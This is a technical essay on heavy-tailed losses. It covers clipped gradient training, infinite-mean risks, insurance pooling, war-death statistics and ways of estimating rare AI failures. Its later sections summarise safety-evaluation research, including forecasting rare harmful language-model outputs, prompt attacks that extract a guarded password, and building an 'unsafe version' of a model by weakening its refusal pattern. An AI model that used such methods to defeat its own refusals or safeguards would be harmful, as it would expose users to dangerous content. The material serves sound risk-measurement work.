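When the noise is nearly symmetric, He's method works even if the noise has an infinite mean, a case earlier theory did not cover. The noise in his experiments meets the symmetry condition exactly, because he draws its size from a power law and then gives it a random sign.

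Costs are one-sided, so catastrophes of the same kind all push the model towards making them rarer. When α is between 1 and 2, training can still converge under one-sided noise, but only at the slower rates. When α is 1 or less, one-sided noise violates even He's basic condition, because the average clipped gradient grows without limit as the clipping threshold τ rises. For Pareto costs with α = 0.5, this average is 19 at τ = 100 and 199 at τ = 10,000. The threshold therefore determines the target of training.

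Nekrasova and colleagues prove rates for α above 1 without assuming symmetry. They assume only that the probability of noise above u is at most a constant times u^(−α), which is true of a Pareto tail with index α. Earlier theorems for clipped SGD assume that the mean of |noise|^α is finite, but that mean is infinite for such a tail, so those theorems apply only with a smaller exponent and a slower rate.

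Their results also show that if a developer keeps τ fixed, the model converges only to within a certain distance of the optimum, which is determined by the bias from clipping. They prove that this remaining error is unavoidable, up to constant factors. Removing it requires a threshold that grows in proportion to K^(1/α), where K is the planned number of steps. For Pareto noise with scale 1, an average of one draw in K exceeds K^(1/α). A run of a million steps would use a threshold of about 10,000 at α = 1.5 and about 285,000 at α = 1.1. The right threshold in theory therefore clips only a few examples, while a small fixed threshold clips the whole tail.

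Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, uses thresholds that grow in the same way and improves the guarantee for a single training run. Earlier error bounds grew in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability. Liu's bound grows like (log(1/δ))^((r−1)/r), as it does for robust estimators of a mean. At r = 1.5 and δ of one in a million, this factor falls from 13.8 to 2.4. The bound shrinks further if the noise spreads over many directions in parameter space, but this extra gain disappears if the noise comes mostly from one kind of catastrophe, because it then lies mainly along one direction.

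### Clipping each example

A program can clip the average gradient of a batch, or it can clip each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose an everyday decision in the audit example has a gradient of length 1 and a catastrophe has a gradient of length 1,000,000. Catastrophes occur once in 100,000 decisions, so they contribute 10 to the average gradient length, while everyday errors contribute 1. Without clipping, catastrophes account for 10/11, or 91%, of the average length. Clipping each example's gradient at τ = 10 reduces the catastrophes' contribution to 10/100,000 = 0.0001 and their share to 0.01%.

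Clipping can therefore change what the model learns. Suppose that one parameter controls how readily the system refers a case to a human. Each everyday error pushes the parameter down with strength 1, because referrals take time, and each catastrophe pushes it up with strength 1,000,000. Averaged over all cases, catastrophes contribute 10 upwards and everyday errors contribute 1 downwards, so the true average push is 9 upwards. If each push is clipped at 10, the average becomes almost exactly 1 downwards, and training makes the system less cautious. Training moves the parameter in the right direction only if the clipping threshold τ is above about 100,000.

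Clipping the batch's average gradient instead preserves more of the catastrophe's effect. A batch of 100 everyday decisions has an average gradient of length 1, so clipping at 10 leaves it unchanged, while the gradient of a batch with a catastrophe is clipped to length 10. Over many batches, the catastrophe's share of the total gradient length is about 1% with batches of 100 and 9% with batches of 1,000. In these examples, the parameter still moves the wrong way.

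*Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) proposes clipping each example with a threshold that grows within the batch. The k-th example gets the threshold σ·k^(1/r), where σ^r is a bound on the mean of |gradient|^r. For non-convex losses, no method can guarantee needing fewer gradients, up to constants. In the audit example, with r = 2 and σ = 3,160, the thresholds in a batch of 10,000 run from 3,160 to 316,000. The catastrophe then contributes 2.1 instead of 10, a 68% share, which is enough to move the referral parameter the right way. In a batch of 64, its share is 15% and the parameter moves the wrong way.

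The method needs large batches. For r = 2, the theorem requires a batch size of σ²T/(Δ₁L), where T is the number of steps, Δ₁ is the initial excess loss and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. In the audit example, if Δ₁L is 100, a run of 100 steps needs batches of 10 million decisions.

Nobile and Grohs also tested the method with ordinary batches. On a ten-parameter problem with power-law noise and batches of 64, it beat standard clipping and SGD with steps of fixed length, without tuning. It also beat ordinary SGD and standard clipping, all three with momentum, at training the image classifier AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, even after counting the extra computing time. In a test with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the team built each step from several small batches. Clipping each small batch trained the model better than the usual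 practice of clipping once after combining them. The tests measured ordinary accuracy and training loss. The power-law noise in the first test was symmetric, and none of the tests included rare errors that were much more harmful than the rest.

### Training without clipping

Several recent results show that other methods reach the same rates without clipping, and he mentions three kinds. Projected SGD returns the parameters to a bounded region after each step, so even a huge gradient can move them no farther than the region's edge. An accelerated form of SGD, which also uses the direction of earlier steps, reaches the optimal rate for convex losses. For non-convex losses, normalized SGD gives every step the same length regardless of the gradient's size. He concludes that the usual theory, which assumes a tail index above 1, may not explain why clipping would be better than these methods.

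Nekrasova and colleagues, however, warn that SGD without clipping may fail when the variance is infinite. This is compatible with the results that He cites for projected SGD, which concern the expected error, averaged over many training runs, and depend on the bounded region. That average can be small even if one run in a thousand goes badly wrong. Nekrasova and colleagues want a guarantee that holds with high confidence for a single run, which is all a company has when it trains one large model. The theory for such guarantees is better developed for SGD with clipping.

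Normalized SGD has a guarantee for single runs. According to Nobile and Grohs, Hübler and colleagues proved in 2024 that it needs the fewest possible gradients for non-convex losses, both on average and with high probability. It has no threshold to tune, but the best step size depends on the initial excess loss.

The effect of normalized SGD on rare harms depends on the batch size. In the referral example, a batch without a catastrophe moves the parameter one step down, and a batch with at least one moves it up by the same amount. The parameter therefore rises on average only if more than half of the batches contain a catastrophe. That takes batches of about 69,300 decisions, the same block size at which the median-of-means estimate begins to reflect the catastrophe. With smaller batches, the parameter falls on average, however severe the catastrophe is, because everyday errors determine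 the direction of most steps.

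## When the expected loss is infinite

Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator both estimate a finite expected loss, which does not exist when the tail index α is 1 or less. They still return a number, but it depends on the sample size or the auditor's settings, and no estimator can give a correct finite value. The published tail indices for cyber losses and nuclear accidents are in this range.

Expected loss also cannot rank systems when it is infinite for all of them. If the loss from a catastrophe follows a Pareto law with α = 0.9, a system that causes a catastrophe once in every hundred decisions has the same infinite expected loss as a system that causes one once in every billion.

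### Averages that grow with the sample

For α below 1, the sum of m losses is of the same order as the largest of them, which grows like m^(1/α). The average of a block of m losses therefore grows like

m^(1/α)/m = m^(1/α − 1).

Median-of-means with a fixed number of blocks grows in the same way, because doubling the sample doubles the length of each block. At α = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so doubling the data doubles the estimate. At α = 0.9 the exponent is 1/9, so once the blocks are long, a thousand times more data only about doubles the estimate. Growth is somewhat faster when blocks are short, because a typical average of m Pareto losses with minimum 1 is about 10.8 · m^(1/9) − 9, and subtracting 9 still has a noticeable effect. The table gives typical median-of-means estimates with 24 blocks.

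| Tail index α | Expected loss | 10,000 losses | 20,000 losses | 10 million losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | infinite | 1,440 | 2,880 | 1.4 million |
| 0.9 | infinite | 12 | 14 | 37 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

If an auditor doubles the sample at α = 0.9, the estimate rises from 12 to 14. This change is within random error, so the auditor may well conclude that the estimate has settled. Slow growth doesn't prove that the mean is infinite either, because the estimate also rises slowly at α = 1.1, where the mean is finite.

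Catoni's estimator converges if the auditor keeps the scale λ fixed, because each loss's influence grows only logarithmically with its size and the logarithm of a power-law loss has a finite mean. But the limit depends on λ. For Pareto losses with α = 0.5, the estimate approaches about 490 when λ is 1/10,000 and about 4,900 when λ is 1/1,000,000.

The data may not show whether the expected loss is finite, since most samples contain none of the rarest losses. Klar notes that a few statisticians have built tests for a finite mean but that such testing faces fundamental difficulties.

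### Why pooling makes things worse

Insurance relies on averaging. If ten organisations with independent losses agree to pay a tenth of the total each, every one of them exchanges its own loss for the average of ten. When the mean is finite and the organisations are averse to risk, they gain from this. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that with infinite-mean Pareto losses they lose. For independent losses with the same α of 1 or less, and any split in which an organisation takes shares of at least two losses and the shares add up to 1,

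P(shared loss exceeds x) > P(own loss exceeds x)

for every x above the minimum loss. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Whatever reserve an organisation holds, pooling makes it more likely to run out.

For α = 1 and two equal shares, a short calculation shows why. No loss is below 1, so the average of two losses reaches x whenever either of them reaches 2x − 1. At least one of them does so with probability

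1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)²,

which is more than 1/x for every x above 1. At x = 10 it is 10.2%, compared with 10% for a single loss, and the true probability is higher still because two moderate losses can also add up to enough. Heavier tails follow from this case. A Pareto loss with α below 1 is a convex function, Y^(1/α), of a Pareto loss Y with α = 1, and the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average.

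Pooling makes each organisation's payments smaller but more frequent. For large x, splitting losses equally among n organisations multiplies each one's probability of paying more than x by about n^(1−α). With ten organisations, the factor is 3.2 at α = 0.5 and 1.3 at α = 0.9. At α = 1.5, where the mean is finite, it is 0.32, so pooling cuts the probability of a very large payment by about two thirds.

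No such theorem can hold when the mean is finite, because a shared loss that exceeded every level more often would have a higher mean, and averaging identically distributed losses leaves the mean unchanged. The theorem also covers infinite-mean losses that occur only after a rare trigger, which is the usual model of an earthquake or a flood. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, show that the more evenly someone spreads a portfolio over such losses, the more likely the total is to exceed any given level. For profits the conclusion is reversed, so an investor gains by backing many research projects whose payoffs have infinite means.

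The penalty for pooling can hold without independence, but not under every form of dependence. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, by Chen and colleagues, covers losses with certain kinds of negative dependence and mixtures of independent and identical losses. If one event causes identical losses everywhere, pooling changes nothing. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) extends the result to some positively dependent losses and gives an example of positive dependence in which it can fail. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) reviews other work that extends the result to further families of infinite-mean distributions.

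Chen and colleagues model a market in which organisations each start with one infinite-mean loss and can trade shares of these losses at market prices. In equilibrium, nobody splits a loss, and at most organisations swap whole losses. Outside investors with no losses of their own and more tolerance for risk can still make everyone better off by taking on some of the losses for a fee. When the losses have finite means, the model has an equilibrium in which each organisation holds a proportional share of every loss.

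Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real records of 1,274 French marine insurance losses and 10,915 costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, both with estimated tail indices below 1. They drew one loss independently from each set and compared the quantiles of the total with the sum of the separate quantiles. The total's quantile was larger at almost every level up to 98.5%. Above that level it was smaller, as it must eventually be because a finite set of records has a largest loss.

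The same happens with any ceiling. Suppose ten organisations share losses equally and no single loss can exceed 1 billion. By another of their theorems, pooling still raises the probability that each organisation pays more than any given amount up to 100 million. Above 100 million, pooling can help, because an organisation on its own might have to pay the full billion.

### A ceiling on harm

The natural objection to everything above is that no real harm is infinite. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) lists some upper limits, such as the world's population for deaths in war, the available energy for earthquakes, and a firm's capitalisation for its operational losses. A firm's capitalisation limits only what the firm can pay, and any harm beyond that falls on other people.

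With a ceiling H, the expected loss is finite for every α. The capped mean counts every loss above H as H. For the Pareto law with minimum 1, it is the area under the curve P(X exceeds x) up to H:

1 + (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α),

or 1 + log H when α = 1.

| Tail index α | Capped mean, H = 10^6 | H = 10^9 | H = 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 63,000 | 2 million |
| 0.9 | 31 | 70 | 149 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 | 29 |
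| 1.1 | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At α = 1.5, an auditor can estimate the expected loss without knowing the ceiling. At α = 0.9, raising the ceiling a thousandfold roughly doubles the expected loss, and at α = 0.5 it multiplies the expected loss by about 32. So when α is below 1, describing the ceiling as "very large but finite" is not enough to determine the expected loss.

A ceiling also does little to make the mean easier to estimate. With α = 0.9 and H = 10^9, the capped mean is 70, but half of all samples of 10,000 average less than about 21. The variance is now finite, but σ is about 120,000, so the error bound for Catoni's estimator at 95% confidence is still about 3,300.

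### Deaths in war

Wars are the best-known case of a very heavy tail with a definite ceiling. No war can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the deaths to a world population of 7.2 billion. Yet as the record grows, the largest conflict's share of all deaths does not appear to shrink towards zero, the way it would if the mean were finite and the sample large enough.

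Their method removes the ceiling, fits a tail and then puts the ceiling back. If L is the smallest loss of interest, they replace each death toll y by

L − H · log((H − y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes tolls far below the ceiling. With the ceiling H at 7.2 billion, 73 million deaths become about 73.4 million, while 3.6 billion become about 5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. The transformed values have no upper limit, so a power-law tail can describe them. Above 145,000 deaths, the fitted index is about 0.63. Reversing the transformation turns the fitted tail back into a distribution that stops at H and has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean because it is not directly visible in the data.

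For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 36.9 million, about 2.1 times the sample average of 17.7 million. Other thresholds give ratios between 1.9 and 2.9. For unscaled death tolls, the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 7.5. The version in Taleb's book fits a heavier tail, with α around 0.53, and its estimated mean is 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample average. About 96% of conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths fall below that estimated mean. Taleb calls the multiple "only a general guideline".

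The ceiling matters less here than it would for a harm with a poorly known ceiling, because we know the world's population fairly well. Raising the ceiling H from 7.2 to 9 billion raises the shadow mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million. When the ceiling is far above ordinary losses, the shadow mean grows roughly like H^(1−α), as the capped mean does. At the same α, a thousandfold uncertainty in the ceiling would make the mean uncertain by a factor of about 13.

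The fitted tail is a bigger source of doubt. No conflict in the data killed more than 19% of the people then alive. With α = 0.63, about 60% of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share, so most of the estimate is extrapolated. The fit is also weakest for the largest wars. Taleb's fitted curve predicts larger wars than history contains, and he reports that the curve passes a test at the 5% level once he removes the two largest events.

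*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics, and *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020) objects that the transformation is arbitrary. Infinitely many others would also respect the ceiling, and each would give a different mean. Taleb and Cirillo defend theirs as smooth, whereas cutting a power law off at H makes the distribution drop abruptly there. They also write that a cut-off gives a higher mean than their method, but it gives a lower one for the war data in Taleb's book. For conflicts above 10,000 deaths, a cut-off gives 19 million and the transformation 31 million. The capped mean, which counts every war beyond the ceiling as killing everyone, would give roughly 36 million. The exact figure therefore does depend on the method, as the objection implies, and varies by a factor of two. But all three methods put the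 mean at least twice as high as the sample average of 9 million.

### Other targets

For an auditor who does not trust any ceiling, the simplest alternative to estimating the mean is to estimate a quantile, because every distribution has quantiles. In a sample of 10,000, the number of losses above the true 99% quantile is 100, give or take 10, however heavy the tail. The quantile therefore lies between the 120th and the 80th largest loss in about 95% of samples. For Pareto losses with α = 0.9, these two losses are typically around 136 and 214, and the true quantile is 167.

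However, a quantile does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. In the audit example, even the 99.9% quantile is an everyday loss, and it would stay the same if each catastrophe were a thousand times as large.

The mean of the worst 1% of cases, which risk managers call expected shortfall or conditional value at risk, includes the losses beyond the 99% quantile, but it is infinite whenever the overall mean is. The other 99% of losses are at or below that quantile and contribute a finite amount to the mean, so the infinite part must come from the worst 1%. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Learning with risk-averse feedback under potentially heavy tails*, train models to reduce this quantity, but their estimator requires a finite variance.

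Averaging only the losses between two quantiles gives a finite mean, with the upper quantile acting like a ceiling on losses. At α = 0.9, the mean of the losses between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles is about 490. Moving the upper limit to the 99.99% quantile raises the mean to about 1,000.

Testing two systems on the same cases can show which is better even when the mean loss is infinite, because shared catastrophes cancel. Suppose that the loss on each case is X + 1 under system C and X + 1.5 under system D, where X follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.9. Both expected losses are infinite, so the difference between them is undefined. But D's loss is 0.5 higher than C's in every case, so a few cases are enough to show that C is better. Testing each system on a separate sample of 10,000 cases would hide this difference, because even the middle fifth of the sample averages ranges from about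 19 to 24.

If one model predicts a and another predicts b, their absolute errors on an outcome y differ by at most |a − b|, however extreme y is. The mean difference in their errors is therefore finite whenever the mean of |a − b| is finite, even if both models have infinite expected error.

This works only if the extreme losses cancel. If D instead made every loss 10% smaller, D would clearly be better, but the mean saving would be infinite. If C and D each cause some extreme losses that the other avoids, the differences can have heavy tails in both directions and no mean.

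Comparing the two loss distributions at every quantile doesn't require a mean either. If C's loss is no higher than D's at every quantile, then putting the same random number between 0 and 1 into both quantile functions never gives C the larger loss. Chen and colleagues point out that anyone who judges a loss only by its distribution and prefers less loss to more must then prefer C, or at least not prefer D. The comparison doesn't rank the systems when their quantile curves cross, as they do when one system has smaller losses from everyday errors and the other has smaller losses from catastrophes.

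## Estimating and sampling the tail directly

Nobody can estimate the harm from catastrophes using only a sample that contains none, whichever average they use. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how severe the harm would be, an assumption about the shape of the tail, a second model that fails more often, or a score that identifies dangerous cases. Each source depends on an assumption that researchers usually cannot test with the sample.

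### A bound from a clean sample

If catastrophes occur at rate q, a sample of n independent decisions contains none with probability (1 − q)^n. An auditor with a clean sample can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate that would make this probability smaller than 5%. The largest remaining rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives the number of clean trials for three common limits. It takes 29 to bound a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

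In the audit example, 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe bound the catastrophe rate at about 0.0003. If the auditor knows that a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000,000, catastrophes add at most about 300 to the expected loss. They actually add 10. The bound of 300 is close to the guaranteed error of median-of-means, 310, but it requires knowing the loss from a catastrophe instead of the standard deviation of all losses.

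Lowering the limit to 10 takes 300,000 decisions without a catastrophe, and the system in the example would produce such a run only about one time in 20. One catastrophe in the sample raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who sees one catastrophe in a sample of 10,000 decisions can conclude only that catastrophes add at most 474 to the average loss.

Srivastava's calculation assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate. If the 10,000 decisions concern 100 customers, and the system treats each customer's requests alike, the effective sample is closer to 100. The limit on the rate is then 3%, and the limit on the cost is about 30,000. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every catastrophe. If they notice only half of them, both limits double.

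The loss per catastrophe is the least reliable input. If these losses are at least 1,000,000 and follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, their average is 11,000,000 and the limit rises from 300 to 3,300. If α is 1 or below, the limit is infinite unless losses have a ceiling.

Srivastava recommends choosing the highest tolerable rate before the test and treating a claim as unresolved if the upper limit on the estimated rate exceeds it. An organisation that tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions would need about 30,000 decisions without a catastrophe, so 10,000 would leave the claim unresolved. This part of the procedure uses ordinary statistics, but Srivastava acknowledges that the procedure as a whole has no empirical validation yet.

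### Extrapolating from the largest losses

Auditors who have seen many fairly large losses can use them to estimate the contribution of larger ones. They choose a threshold h, fit a Pareto tail to the losses above it, and replace the observed average of those losses with the average that the fit implies. If a fraction p of the n losses exceeds h, the estimate of the expected loss is

(sum of the losses up to h)/n + p · h · α/(α − 1).

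The fitted part includes losses larger than any in the sample. For 10,000 Pareto losses with α = 1.5, the worst 1% lie above about 21.5 and contribute 0.65 to the expected loss of 3. The Hill estimate of α from these 100 losses has a standard error of 0.15, so estimates from 1.2 to 1.8 are plausible, and they give contributions from 1.29 down to 0.48. If the true α is 1.1, the worst 1% contribute 7.2 to an expected loss of 11. Plausible estimates of α then run from 0.88 to 1.32, and they give contributions from infinity down to 2.7.

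Extrapolation also assumes that the rarest losses come from the same process as the moderately large ones, which is false in the audit example. Extrapolating from a clean sample with a Hill estimate of about 6 adds only about 0.03 to the expected loss and implies that losses above 1,000,000 occur about once in 10^34 decisions.

### Forecasting from near misses

Language models can supply a kind of information that the audit lacks. A model that answers a dangerous request safely may still have had some chance of answering it harmfully, and a developer can measure that chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability of the request. Their Gumbel-tail method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment:

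1. For each request, measure the elicitation probability p.
2. Convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share of all requests that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share, log(share) ≈ a · score + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n requests.

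The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the distribution of a sample's largest value can approach as the sample grows. When the largest score approaches a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share is nearly a straight line at high scores. Under the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p by the same factor.

To see how quickly the risk can rise, suppose the line has a = −2, which makes the factor √10, or about 3.2. Suppose also that one request in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.1%.

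| One request in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00007% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 64% |

The average elicitation probability under this line is about one in 10,000, and requests rarer than one in 1,000 account for 94% of it. An evaluation that samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests would contain a harmful answer only about one time in ten, as with the audit of 10,000 decisions. The elicitation probabilities are informative even when every answer is safe.

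Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another language model wrote 100,000 requests. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared it with the highest elicitation probability among a separate 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute.

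The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts' average miss was a factor of about 100 with 100 requests in the evaluation and about 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. If that 72% and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The paper's most favourable figure is 86% within a factor of ten, for misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000.

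The method did better when the probabilities were high. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, such as seeking power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by only 0.06 orders of magnitude, partly because a probability close to 1 leaves little room for error.

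### When the evaluation lacks a kind of input

The Gumbel-tail forecasts for dangerous substances were too low only 34% of the time, so they mostly erred on the cautious side. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the opposite on requests from real users. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

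Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. One is chance, since ten scores do not determine a line precisely. Another is that the usual way of estimating how rare each score is makes the line slightly too steep on average, which pushes forecasts up. A third is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if high scores thin out more slowly than the straight line implies and too high if they thin out faster.

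The largest errors can come from a kind of input missing from the evaluation. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret and about 0.32% of the prompts are specially optimised attacks. An evaluation of 44 prompts contains no attacks 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one 94% of the time. When the evaluation contains no attacks, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The audit example has the same problem, with catastrophes in place of attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict scores on rare ones if the common scores carry little information about the rare scores.

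The difference between the two studies is probably due to the source of the requests. In the tests on dangerous substances, one fixed instruction generated all the requests for a substance, so the tests were unlikely to miss a kind of request, whereas real users send more varied requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. In the password example, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version for the toxic prompts cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts.

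A model can also become easier to forecast by becoming riskier. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method therefore ignores any change to a score that would make the model riskier. The training also needs a set of inputs large enough to include the rare kind that cause harm, so a developer cannot use it to make a catastrophe predictable without having seen an example.

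### Capping claims and adding a loading

Insurers have long had to set prices using data from years with few or no very large claims. They separate ordinary claims, which recent data describe well, from exceptional ones, which require a longer record. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, covers the subject in its chapter on losses. BattleActs' study guide to that chapter, *Werner06.LossLAE*, lists calculating an excess loss factor for large individual losses as a skill to practise.

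*Addressing an Imbalanced Fundamental Insurance equation*, a set of exam notes, describes two versions. In one, the actuary caps every claim at a fixed amount and adds a loading, based on a long-term average, for the expected cost above the cap. The cap should be high enough to leave ordinary claims intact and low enough to keep the capped average stable from year to year. In the other, the actuary removes the exceptional claims and multiplies the rest by a factor that allows for them.

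Werner and Modlin give an example in which 7,500 claims cost $18,750,000, an average of $2,500. One more claim of $5 million would raise the average to about $3,170. If claims were capped at $100,000 and no other claim exceeded the cap, the average would be about $2,510, and the remaining $4.9 million would enter the long-term record.

The same method works in the audit example if the auditor has a record of past decisions. With each loss capped at 100, the average loss over 10,000 decisions is about 1 whether or not the sample contains a catastrophe. A record of a million earlier decisions contains about ten catastrophes, whose losses above the cap average 10 per decision. Adding the two averages gives an estimate of 11, give or take about 3. Robust estimators such as median-of-means also limit the influence of extreme losses, but they do not add back what they remove, so an auditor could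 use median-of-means for everyday losses and a loading for the rest.

Multiplying the everyday average by a factor, instead of adding a loading, also assumes that catastrophic losses change in proportion to everyday losses. In the audit example, the expected loss is 11 times the everyday average, so the factor would be 11. If a new version of the system reduces everyday losses by a fifth and leaves catastrophes unchanged, the factor gives an expected loss of 8.8 times the original everyday average, but the true figure is 10.8. Adding a loading of 10 gives the correct result.

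Both versions fail if the long record describes a different process. An organisation that replaces its model every few months may never accumulate a million decisions from a single model. If α is 1 or less, the loading has no stable value.

### Importance sampling

A developer can also use importance sampling, which means sampling rare failures more often on purpose and then correcting the estimate for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular request.

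They first showed how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without using jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer, the model's most likely | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
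| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes may account for part of the increase. A judge that mislabeled one in 10,000 safe answers as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer was safe. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B suggest that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on their answers.

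To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues draw answers x₁, …, x_k from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/k) · [ h(x₁) · p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) · p(x_k)/q(x_k) ].

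Weighting each answer by p(x)/q(x) makes it count less the more the unsafe version overproduces it. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can.

If the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, with the harmful answers in the same relative proportions, the ratio of each harmful answer's probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version is 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need five million answers to be as precise.

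Actual savings are much smaller because the proportions do differ. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The ideal unsafe version would give only harmful answers, each in proportion to its probability under the original model. Every term in the sum would then be identical, and one answer would be enough. Building this version would require already knowing which answers are harmful and how likely they are. Angell and colleagues approximate it by weakening the internal activity pattern associated with refusing requests. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities for each word and switch to the original model after the first few words. The later words have the same probability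 under both models, so they cancel out of the ratio. They choose the strength of each adjustment by testing settings on a sample of the requests.

The main danger is a kind of harmful answer that the original model gives more often than the unsafe version. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with probability one in 20,000. The unsafe version gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in a million. With 500 answers from the unsafe version, the estimate is almost always about one in 20,000, half the true total. About once in 2,000 attempts, the sample includes an answer of the second kind, whose probability ratio of 50 raises the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimator is itself heavy-tailed, so the developer is in the same position as the auditor who sees no catastrophe.

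The tests could not rule this out for the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers to each request and left out requests where none was harmful. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, a sample of that size contains one on average. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The method also requires the model's weights, so outside auditors can use it only on models whose weights they can obtain. A probability for one request may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times. For Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to one request was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst rewording of that request.

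They then used probabilities measured on 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the 25 rewordings of each request at random, so almost every original request appears in both groups. The test shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk from new kinds of request.

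### Sampling in stages

People without access to a model's weights can reach rare behaviour in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power. They start with a set of random prompts and keep the fraction that produced the worst answers. They then change these prompts at random, accepting a change only if the new answer is at least as bad as the current threshold. They raise the threshold and repeat until enough answers reach the target.

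If each stage keeps the worst tenth, and 30 of 100 answers reach the target after three stages, the estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 30/100 = 0.0003.

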